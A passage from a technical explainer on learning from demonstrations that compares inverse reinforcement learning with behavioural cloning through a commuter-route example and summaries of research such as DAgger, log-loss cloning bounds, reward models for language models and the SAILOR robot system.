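| $8, as in the log | 84% | 84% |
| Free | 88% | 62% |
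| $16 | 24% | 94% |

A machine that used this reward to drive for her would do badly even at the old toll. It would take the bridge every day, which is worth −6 to her, when the route on the right is worth −5, a loss of 1. At $16 it would still take the bridge, and the loss would grow to 5, as bad as 25 extra minutes of driving. Predicting choices near the data is therefore a much weaker test of a reward than optimising it.

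The model that predicts behaviour best may even have the wrong goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal could reach 100%, but small errors about how the work leads to the goal could push it below 99%. The difference becomes clear only when a shortcut appears and the first model wrongly predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

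Steinhardt and Evans's example of a long-term smoker is harder to resolve with better tests. He would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available, so a model in which he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many new situations. We might still want an assistant to avoid offering him cigarettes, because of what we understand about addiction rather than because a prediction failed. They conclude that predicting actions is "neither necessary nor sufficient for learning human values". They mention proposals to rely on the choices people make after careful reflection, but say these are still hard to turn into practical algorithms.

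A method can also use a reward without trying to discover a goal. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also by Christiano, interprets Abbeel and Ng's algorithm this way. In each round, the weights form a classifier that separates the person's feature totals from those of the policies found so far. The planner then looks for a policy that the classifier would mistake for the person's. This explains the strange weights in the earlier example, where the third round gave the driver +0.26 per minute. The weight was positive because the blend of policies spent fewer minutes on the road than she did, not because she liked long drives.

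Christiano gives the example of a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star and the machine can't learn to do the same. The classifier may then use star collection to identify human play. A machine trained to be classified as human could spend its time trying to collect stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. He suggests letting the person inspect the classifier and stop collecting stars in later demonstrations.

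Even when the algorithm works, the machine copies every habit that the features measure and never does better than the person. A machine that matches the short-sighted driver's average minutes and tolls will pay for the bridge about as often as she does. If the machine is meant to do better than she does, the model must include some account of which choices were mistakes.

### Including known biases in the model

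One way to supply that account is to write specific biases into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply with delay at first and more slowly after that. If a reward d days away is divided by 1 + d, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so a person who discounts this way plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

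Their model calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, degrees of discounting and amounts of random error, given the person's actions. In one test, a simulated person went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoided passing a doughnut shop. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as random error.

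The researchers also asked 50 people, and 54% said that the person preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, this is hard to distinguish from an even split. Still, it shows that many people don't assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one. Agreeing with human judges is also different from being right about a real person's preferences, which nobody could check here.

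Steinhardt and Evans applied the same idea to someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days of waiting, a model that allowed only for random error assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person did the work, the model treated the whole sequence as random error, and its estimate returned almost to its starting value. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

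In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model a different limitation, which is that people plan only a little before they act and then plan again. Their simulated people can fail even when they pursue a goal sensibly, so the method can infer a goal from a failed attempt.

Modelling a bias correctly removes an error, and can also let us learn preferences that we couldn't learn from someone who plans the whole route. Suppose we know that a driver has a weight of −0.2 per minute and never makes random mistakes, but we don't know her weight per dollar. If she plans the whole route, she turns right at the fork whenever her weight per dollar is below −0.375, so we can't tell a weight of −0.5 from −1. If she looks only one road ahead, she turns left and has to choose at the river. She takes the bridge there if her weight is −0.5 and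 the detour if it is −1, so we can tell the two weights apart.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight types of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and random error, by altering the standard planning equations. They then measured how much probability a learner would assign to the true reward if given the exact type and strength of irrationality. In small random problems with 30-step demonstrations, seven of the eight types were more informative about the reward than perfect rationality at some strength, but less informative at many other strengths.

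The advantage depends on knowing how the person is irrational. In Chan and colleagues' experiments with simulated people, treating systematically biased people as noisily rational could give worse results than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the initial guess about the reward. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than assuming noisy rationality. This is encouraging for a designer who knows that drivers tend to be short-sighted but not by how much, though less helpful for one who doesn't know which biases matter.

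### Learning the planner from data

A designer who can't list the biases might try to learn them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning. The network takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. To infer a new reward, they hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the policy matches the person's behaviour.

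Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that a network can't learn both the planner and the rewards from behaviour without some further assumption, so Shah and colleagues tried two. In one version, the network first learned from tasks where the rewards were known. In the other, it first learned to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The tests used 14-by-14 grids and 12 types of simulated demonstrator: one optimal, five biased, and a noisy version of each.

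The first two columns of results show how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner earned using the inferred reward. The last column shows how often each method predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions when the walls had moved but the rewards had not.

| Assumption about the planner | Reward earned, all demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
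|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to be noisily rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned with the rewards, from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning calculation instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

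Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network outweighed this benefit. Their detailed results support that conclusion only for demonstrators without random noise, where the exact planner averaged 96% and the planner learned from known rewards averaged 87%. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner made the wrong assumption about noise and averaged 48%, while the learned one averaged 92%.

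The last two rows show more clearly than any of the thought experiments that predicting actions well is different from recovering the goal. The method that learned everything from scratch predicted actions best, even on new layouts, but its reward was almost useless to a machine that planned properly. Its planner and reward were both wrong, and their errors cancelled out when the two were used together. The exact planner recovered the goal almost perfectly but predicted only a quarter of the actions. Several actions are often equally good in these grids, so a model with the right goal can still predict the wrong move.

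The method that learned from scratch would have been the best of the six for an engineer who only wants predictions. An engineer who wants to optimise the reward needs outside information, such as tasks where the person's goal is already known. The driver could provide this by saying before some trips that she wants the fastest route regardless of tolls. The engineer could then learn how she plans from her mistakes on those trips. This would help on other trips only if she plans the same way there, which Shah and colleagues describe as a strong assumption.

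### Which errors are harmless

No list of biases will ever be complete, so it matters which remaining errors a model can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact criterion. They treat a learned reward as good enough if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. They prove that two rewards do this in a given environment exactly when one can be turned into the other by three kinds of change:

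- multiplying the reward by a positive number
- potential shaping, the bonuses and penalties that cancel along a route
- moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action without changing its average

A wrong assumption about how people behave is harmless if the person acts exactly as the model would predict for someone with one of these equivalent rewards. For example, if the driver is twice as consistent as the model assumes, she behaves like someone with weights of −0.4 and −1.0, which are double her true weights. The model still correctly infers that an hour is worth $24 to her. The short-sighted driver behaves like someone who enjoys tolls. This error is harmful because no combination of the three changes turns her true reward into the reward of someone who enjoys tolls.

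A designer can use the criterion to check a suspected bias, but has to know what the bias is first. The criterion also concerns the ranking in only one environment, so an error that is harmless on the old roads may still matter on new ones. Skalse and Abate expect some misspecification to always remain, except possibly in narrow domains, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeats this judgement in 2024. Choosing between a few roads may be such a domain if the driver knows them.

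### What a clone avoids and what it gives up

A clone copies the driver's behaviour without inferring her reasons, so it can reproduce a habit or a bias without treating it as a preference. If the toll rises to $6 and she keeps choosing as before, a clone that predicts she takes B on 73% of trips is still accurate.

The designer's choice of inputs still matters. A clone that scores each option only by the minutes and toll of the next road would learn the short-sighted driver's weights exactly. Let a be her weight per minute saved and b her weight per dollar of toll. Her choices at the fork give 10a = 2, and those at the river, where the bridge saves 35 minutes for $8, give 35a − 8b = 3, so a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. The clone then correctly predicts that she will take the bridge on 24% of trips when the toll is $16. It succeeds because its inputs match what she considers, and it would fail with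 the same inputs if she planned the whole route.

The clone has no basis for separating the driver's goal from her mistakes. It can't predict that she will turn right more often once a navigation app shows her the whole route, and a car that copies it will keep turning left. Christiano writes that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads to mimicry "and no farther". He thinks IRL helps machines outperform people through its model of their errors, which determines which parts of their behaviour the machine should discard. He doesn't think mimicry is a permanent limit, since the people giving demonstrations can use AI systems to improve their own performance. For example, a driver who uses the navigation app while recording her trips would give the clone better routes to copy.

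## When is behavioural cloning the better choice?

A behavioural clone needs neither a planner nor a theory of what the driver wants. The standard objection is that small mistakes add up once the clone is driving. Theoretical work since 2010 has shown that this problem is serious for some kinds of action and minor for others.

### How small mistakes add up

Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption, because a cloned policy's actions affect which states it reaches next. They showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps.

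Suppose a clone drives the car along a route with 20 junctions, takes a wrong turn at 1% of them, and never finds its way back. A wrong turn leads to streets that don't appear in the driver's log. The chance that the clone has gone wrong by junction t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summing these chances over the route gives an average of 2.0 junctions off course per trip. On a route with 40 junctions the average is 7.2, so doubling the length multiplies the error by almost four. A clone that always recovered at once would average only 0.2 junctions off course on the shorter route and 0.4 on the longer one.

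For the general case, let ε be the clone's average error rate in the states the expert visits. Let T be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The clone makes a mistake somewhere along the expert's route with probability at most Tε, and everything after that mistake can cost at most T. So the total expected cost J satisfies

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

This bound gives 4 for the shorter route and 16 for the longer one, both well above the figures in the example. But in some problems the loss does grow quadratically, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

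A model that only predicts the driver's next turn doesn't have this problem, because she does the driving and the model receives her actual position at every junction. The problem returns when the model forecasts a whole route, since each prediction then starts from the previous one.

IRL is less vulnerable than behavioural cloning to errors that take the driver off the demonstrated routes, because a planner with an accurate map can find a way back from any street. However, the learned reward still has to be sensible on streets that don't appear in the demonstrations.

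### Asking the expert for corrections

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which keeps the method supervised but changes where the data come from:

1. Train a clone on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the clone act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in those states, and add her answers to the data.
4. Train a new clone on all the data and go back to step 2. At the end, keep the version that does best in validation.

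The clone therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes. If ε now stands for the error rate in the states the clone itself visits, the extra cost is at most uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the driver could always make up for a wrong turn at a cost of two junctions, u would be 2. The bound would then be 0.4 for the 20-junction route and 0.8 for the 40-junction one, so it grows in proportion to the length. (The full guarantee adds a constant, and the number of rounds it requires grows roughly in proportion to uT.)

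The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If a wrong turn leads onto a motorway with no exits, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. Ross and colleagues reported that DAgger did better than earlier methods in a kart-racing game, with corrections from a person, and in Super Mario Bros., with corrections from a near-optimal planner.

DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training. A commuter might answer a few questions about streets she never uses, but not thousands, and her answers may not match what she would actually do there.

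### A bound that doesn't depend on the length of the trip

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that a clone can often do well without corrections. They analysed cloning with *log loss*, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each recorded action. Their simplest result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that her policy is one of a finite set Π of candidates, and that the total reward for a trip lies between 0 and R. After n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's loss of reward is at most a constant times

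R · log(|Π| / δ) / n

The number of steps, T, does not appear.

A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose there are N candidate rules, each of which gives a single turn for every state. Log loss eliminates any rule that contradicts a recorded turn, because the rule gave that turn zero probability. A rule that would disagree with the driver at some point on at least a share p of her trips survives n recorded trips with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ᵖⁿ. The chance that any such rule survives is therefore at most N·e⁻ᵖⁿ, which equals δ when p = log(N/δ)/n. The clone's trip is identical to hers until the first disagreement, after which the clone can lose at most R. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss is therefore at most R·p.

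The same reasoning gives the older bound if we set R to T and p to its largest possible value, Tε. The older analysis multiplies an error rate per step by the number of steps, while Foster and colleagues count whole trips. A longer trip gives the clone more chances to go wrong, but the trip's recording also contains more turns that can expose a bad rule.

The formula also implies that a clone with good features needs fewer trips to learn from. In a town with 100 junctions and three turns at each, a clone that memorises a turn for each junction has 3¹⁰⁰ possible rules. A clone that takes the toll road whenever it saves enough minutes per dollar might have 100 rules, one for each possible threshold. With δ at 5%, the first clone needs about 2,260 trips to bring p down to 5% under the simplified argument, and the second needs about 150.

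The result has limits even on familiar roads. If each extra minute lowers the driver's reward, R grows with the length of the trip, and so does the bound. If the clone learns a separate rule for each time step, log |Π| also grows with the length of the trip. For a driver who varies her choices, the bound on the loss shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of demonstrations.

The learner also has to be able to represent the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that can't reproduce the expert exactly. It still treats quadratic error growth as an obstacle to cloning in that case, and uses interactive methods to avoid it.

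### Steering is harder to copy than turning

The simplified argument assumes that the clone matches the driver exactly on most trips. A clone can do this when choosing between left and right, but not when choosing a steering angle. Turning the wheel 3.01 degrees instead of 3 counts as a disagreement, so p is always 1 and the bound is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the difficulty is inherent in some problems, not just a weakness of the proof. Their learner has recordings of the expert but doesn't know the dynamics and can't practise. The expert's policy is smooth and deterministic, and the dynamics are stable, so disturbances die away by themselves. Even under these mild conditions, there are problems in which any smooth, deterministic clone makes larger errors while acting than on the expert's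 states, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Here is how a small error can grow in a stable system. Suppose two vans both drift back to the centre of the lane when nobody touches the wheel, so that the distance from the centre halves at each step. The vans respond to steering in opposite directions:

- van A: next distance = 0.5 × distance − steering
- van B: next distance = 0.5 × distance + steering

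An expert in van A steers by 0.7 times the van's distance from the centre, which leaves the van a fifth as far away, on the other side. In van B, the same rule multiplies the distance by 1.2 at each step, so an error of 1 centimetre grows to 38 centimetres after 20 steps and to almost 15 metres after 40.

Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of systems that a learner can't tell apart from recordings of the expert. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would copy the expert's recorded actions poorly. A simple policy that copies those actions closely makes one of the two systems unstable.

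Several changes to the assumptions alter the result:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| The clone commits to several actions at a time (*action chunking*) | Can avoid the exponential growth |
| The clone's randomness varies with the state, as in *diffusion policies*, which turn random noise into actions | Can avoid the exponential growth |
| The expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of states | Ordinary cloning works, with limited growth in errors |
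| The learner knows the dynamics | Methods exist that avoid the problem, though they may take too much computation |
| The dynamics are unstable | Exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that learns only from recordings |

In a simulation of one of the hard systems, ordinary behavioural cloning did badly, a diffusion policy did better, and action chunking improved it further. But over time, doing nothing beat every learned policy, because the system was stable.

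These lower bounds depend on the form of the final policy, not on how the learner found it. Learning a reward from the same recordings would therefore not help if the resulting policy were still smooth and simple and the dynamics were still unknown. When IRL does avoid this kind of error, it is probably because the learner has a model of how the vehicle responds or has been able to practise.

### When the roads change

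Foster's and Simchowitz's results both concern the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations. In the simplified argument, p is the share of trips *on the old roads* where the clone would disagree with the driver. If a bypass opens and she switches to it, a clone that agreed with her on 99.9% of old trips could be wrong on every new one. Recording more old trips would improve the clone's agreement with her only on the old roads.

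So a good guarantee for cloning is not evidence that it will work on new roads. But IRL would not necessarily do better there. In the random test problems, IRL trained in one environment did slightly worse than a clone in unseen environments.

### Conditions that favour a clone

Cloning works best when the recordings cover the conditions in which the model will be used. Suppose the driver's log includes hundreds of mornings with closures, toll changes and heavy traffic, and the clone receives each of these as an input. The clone can then learn from the log how the driver responds to a closure, and a planner would add little. A much larger log of ordinary mornings would not teach it this.

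A clone also has the advantage when nobody has an accurate model of the dynamics. Suppose a faulty map update lists the travel time on toll road B as 20 minutes instead of 10, the same as on the free road A. A planner using this map and the driver's usual weights would predict that she takes B on 27% of trips instead of 73%. The real road hasn't changed, so neither does her behaviour, and a clone that doesn't use the map still predicts it correctly. An engineer may have no usable simulator at all for a robot handling soft materials or for a pedestrian in a crowd.

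Some behaviour is easier to describe as a rule than as a goal. A courier who drives to the next address on a dispatcher's list follows a very simple policy, which a clone can learn if it receives the list as an input. To explain the order of the stops with a reward, the modeller would have to reconstruct the dispatcher's reasons, such as delivery windows and the way parcels are stacked in the van.

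Cloning also has an advantage when people act out of habit. Tran and colleagues point out that the usual planning models require the state to contain everything relevant to the next decision, and that habitual plans and memory can violate this condition. Suppose the driver takes B on 73% of mornings overall, but repeats the previous morning's choice 95% of the time. She switches on 5% of mornings, half of them from A to B. Since she takes A on 27% of mornings, the chance that she takes B the morning after taking A is only 9%. A planner that uses only minutes and tolls predicts a 73% chance of B every day, whereas a clone that has yesterday's road as an input can learn from the log that the chance drops to 9% after a morning on A.

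A designer could also add "same road as yesterday" as a reward feature. IRL would then fit the habit as well as behavioural cloning does, but the feature's weight would measure inertia rather than a preference.

### Cloned road users

Developers of self-driving cars use models of human drivers to judge whether a careful person could have avoided a collision, and to fill simulations with realistic traffic. Many of these models learn from large collections of recorded driving, which should suit cloning well.

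Cornelisse (2025), writing after a workshop on models of human road users, writes in *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving* that researchers have become quite good at modelling ordinary driving. In her view, they have also made progress on conflicts between road users in small, controlled settings, but find it difficult to extend this to rare and dangerous situations. She suggests this is probably because the data are sparse and sensitive and because people react to danger in many different ways.

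Her assessment covers simulated road users in general, including models built on explicit theories of driving. But we would expect the same pattern from clones, because driving data contains millions of examples of ordinary traffic and few near-collisions. The cloned driver in the merging experiment had the same trouble because its data contained no forced merges.

Cornelisse also reports that training simulated road users in a closed loop makes them much easier to control. Like DAgger, closed-loop training exposes a model to the consequences of its own actions.

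Progress is hard to measure. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a widely used benchmark, gives each model an overall realism score, and Cornelisse says it is hard to tell how much better 0.78 is than 0.76. That score could also rise because a model improved on ordinary driving while remaining poor at the conflicts that matter most for safety. She calls for more benchmarks that focus on rare events.

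Tran and colleagues (August 2026) accept that a learned policy can be enough for predicting routes. But they warn that a neural policy that is accurate at each junction may still produce routes that never reach the destination, and may wrongly predict where traffic will go when a road closes. A planner on a road map avoids the first problem because it considers only routes that end at the destination.

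### When judging is easier than acting

Developers of language models face a similar choice between training behaviour directly and learning a reward. They collect pairs of answers and record which one people prefer. They can then adjust the model directly to make the preferred answers more likely, or train a reward model on the preferences and use reinforcement learning to find answers that score well. The two-stage method usually works better, which is puzzling because the reward model contains no information that wasn't already in the preferences.

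Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, first proved that under ideal conditions the detour through a reward achieves nothing. Any policy π defines a reward for a complete answer, namely the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to each word:

r(answer) = Σ log π(word | preceding words)

This relationship is also why a learned reward can simply encode a cloned policy. If the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that policies define in this way, fitting the reward is the same statistical problem as fitting the policy. With exact optimisation, both methods produce the same policy.

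They then tested whether the advantage disappears in practice. They trained models from Pythia, a family of small language models, to summarise posts. Both methods used the same starting model, preference data and optimiser. In the two-stage method, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o, a larger language model, judged the results.

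When the researchers trained both methods on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference data, the two-stage method consistently won 10 to 12 percentage points more of its comparisons than the other.

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations, such as differences in regularisation or the benefit of extra samples, and found evidence that none of them accounted for the whole gap. They hypothesise instead that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. In their maze example, a reward model only has to learn that routes which reach the exit without going through walls are better than all others, while a model that learns a policy directly has to learn the right direction in every cell.

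On one account, training a reward model first tends to produce a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas direct training has to search all policies.

If the hypothesis is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is no simpler than acting. The researchers tested this in two ways. In the first test, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. In the second, the researchers scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written reference in the same order. A perfect judge would need to know the reference, and a model that knows the reference can copy it.

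For ordinary summaries, an extra round of training with the reward model improved a model already trained directly on the preferences. For two-word summaries, the same round raised the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point, and with ROUGE-L it gave no improvement.

Both results fit the prediction. GPT-4o supplied the preferences for the two-word test, but this probably doesn't explain the change, because the reward model still helped in another test where GPT-4o had labelled ordinary summaries. But the evidence comes from one language task, and the rewards came from preferences between answers, not from demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues present the hypothesis as the one they failed to disprove.

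The two-word result is similar to the driver's single choice between two roads, where learning a reward added nothing to a clone with the same features. The hypothesis also suggests that a short list of features helps over longer journeys by keeping the reward simple. Swamy and colleagues rely on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions, whereas a designer who allows only two weights imposes simplicity from the start.

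They also predict that the gap will close with unlimited data, since enough examples would determine the right action everywhere. For summarisation, they saw no sign of the gap closing within the data they had.

### Learning a reward to repair a clone

An engineer doesn't have to choose between the two approaches. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, built a system that starts with a clone and uses a learned reward to correct it while it is acting. SAILOR works as follows:

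1. A cloned diffusion policy proposes the next eight actions.
2. The system generates many small changes to this plan. A *world model*, a neural network trained to predict the results of actions, estimates where each changed plan would lead.
3. A learned reward scores the predicted states, and another network estimates the reward that would follow after the eighth action.
4. The system concentrates its search on the changes that scored best and repeats the process a few times. It then carries out the first action of the corrected plan and starts again.

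The reward is trained to give high scores to states from the expert's demonstrations and low scores to states from the system's own attempts. Apart from a term that stabilises training, the quantity it minimises is

average score of the system's states − average score of the expert's states

If the reward were linear, this would equal w·(the system's average features − the expert's), and minimising it would closely resemble the weight-finding step of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. SAILOR's reward is instead a neural network that takes camera images and the robot's position as raw inputs, so nobody has to choose features.

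During training, the system also periodically trains the clone on the corrected actions. This is a form of DAgger in which the planner replaces the human expert.

Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door, stacking objects and using a tool to push a cube. It succeeded more often than a diffusion policy cloned from the same demonstrations on every task and with every amount of data they tried. The difference was largest with few demonstrations, which they attribute to learning to judge as well as to act. They then gave the clone 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations. Its success rate levelled off after about 100 and was still below SAILOR's with 200.

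The clone was at an important disadvantage because only SAILOR could practise in the test environment. A third method also learned a reward and practised there, but it had no world model and adjusted the cloned policy directly. It didn't match SAILOR even with five times as much practice. A learned reward and practice therefore don't fully explain SAILOR's result, and its ability to predict the consequences of actions seems to have made a large difference. The researchers didn't test a clone trained on human corrections, which would have been a natural competitor.

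A planner that searches hard enough can sometimes find actions that score well under a learned reward but don't achieve the task. Jain and colleagues tested for this by letting SAILOR consider eight times as many plans as in training, and its success rate did not fall. However, the robot always faced the same kind of task as in the demonstrations, so the experiments don't show how well the reward would work in a changed environment.

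To predict travellers' routes, Tran and colleagues instead propose keeping the road map, destination and planning calculation explicit, and using neural networks for details such as how preferences vary with the weather or between people. This would retain some of the flexibility of behavioural cloning while ensuring that every predicted route is possible.

SAILOR's ability to recover from mistakes would be a drawback when predicting the behaviour of a driver who misses her exit and drives around lost for ten minutes. A behavioural clone trained on enough recordings of lost drivers might predict it better.
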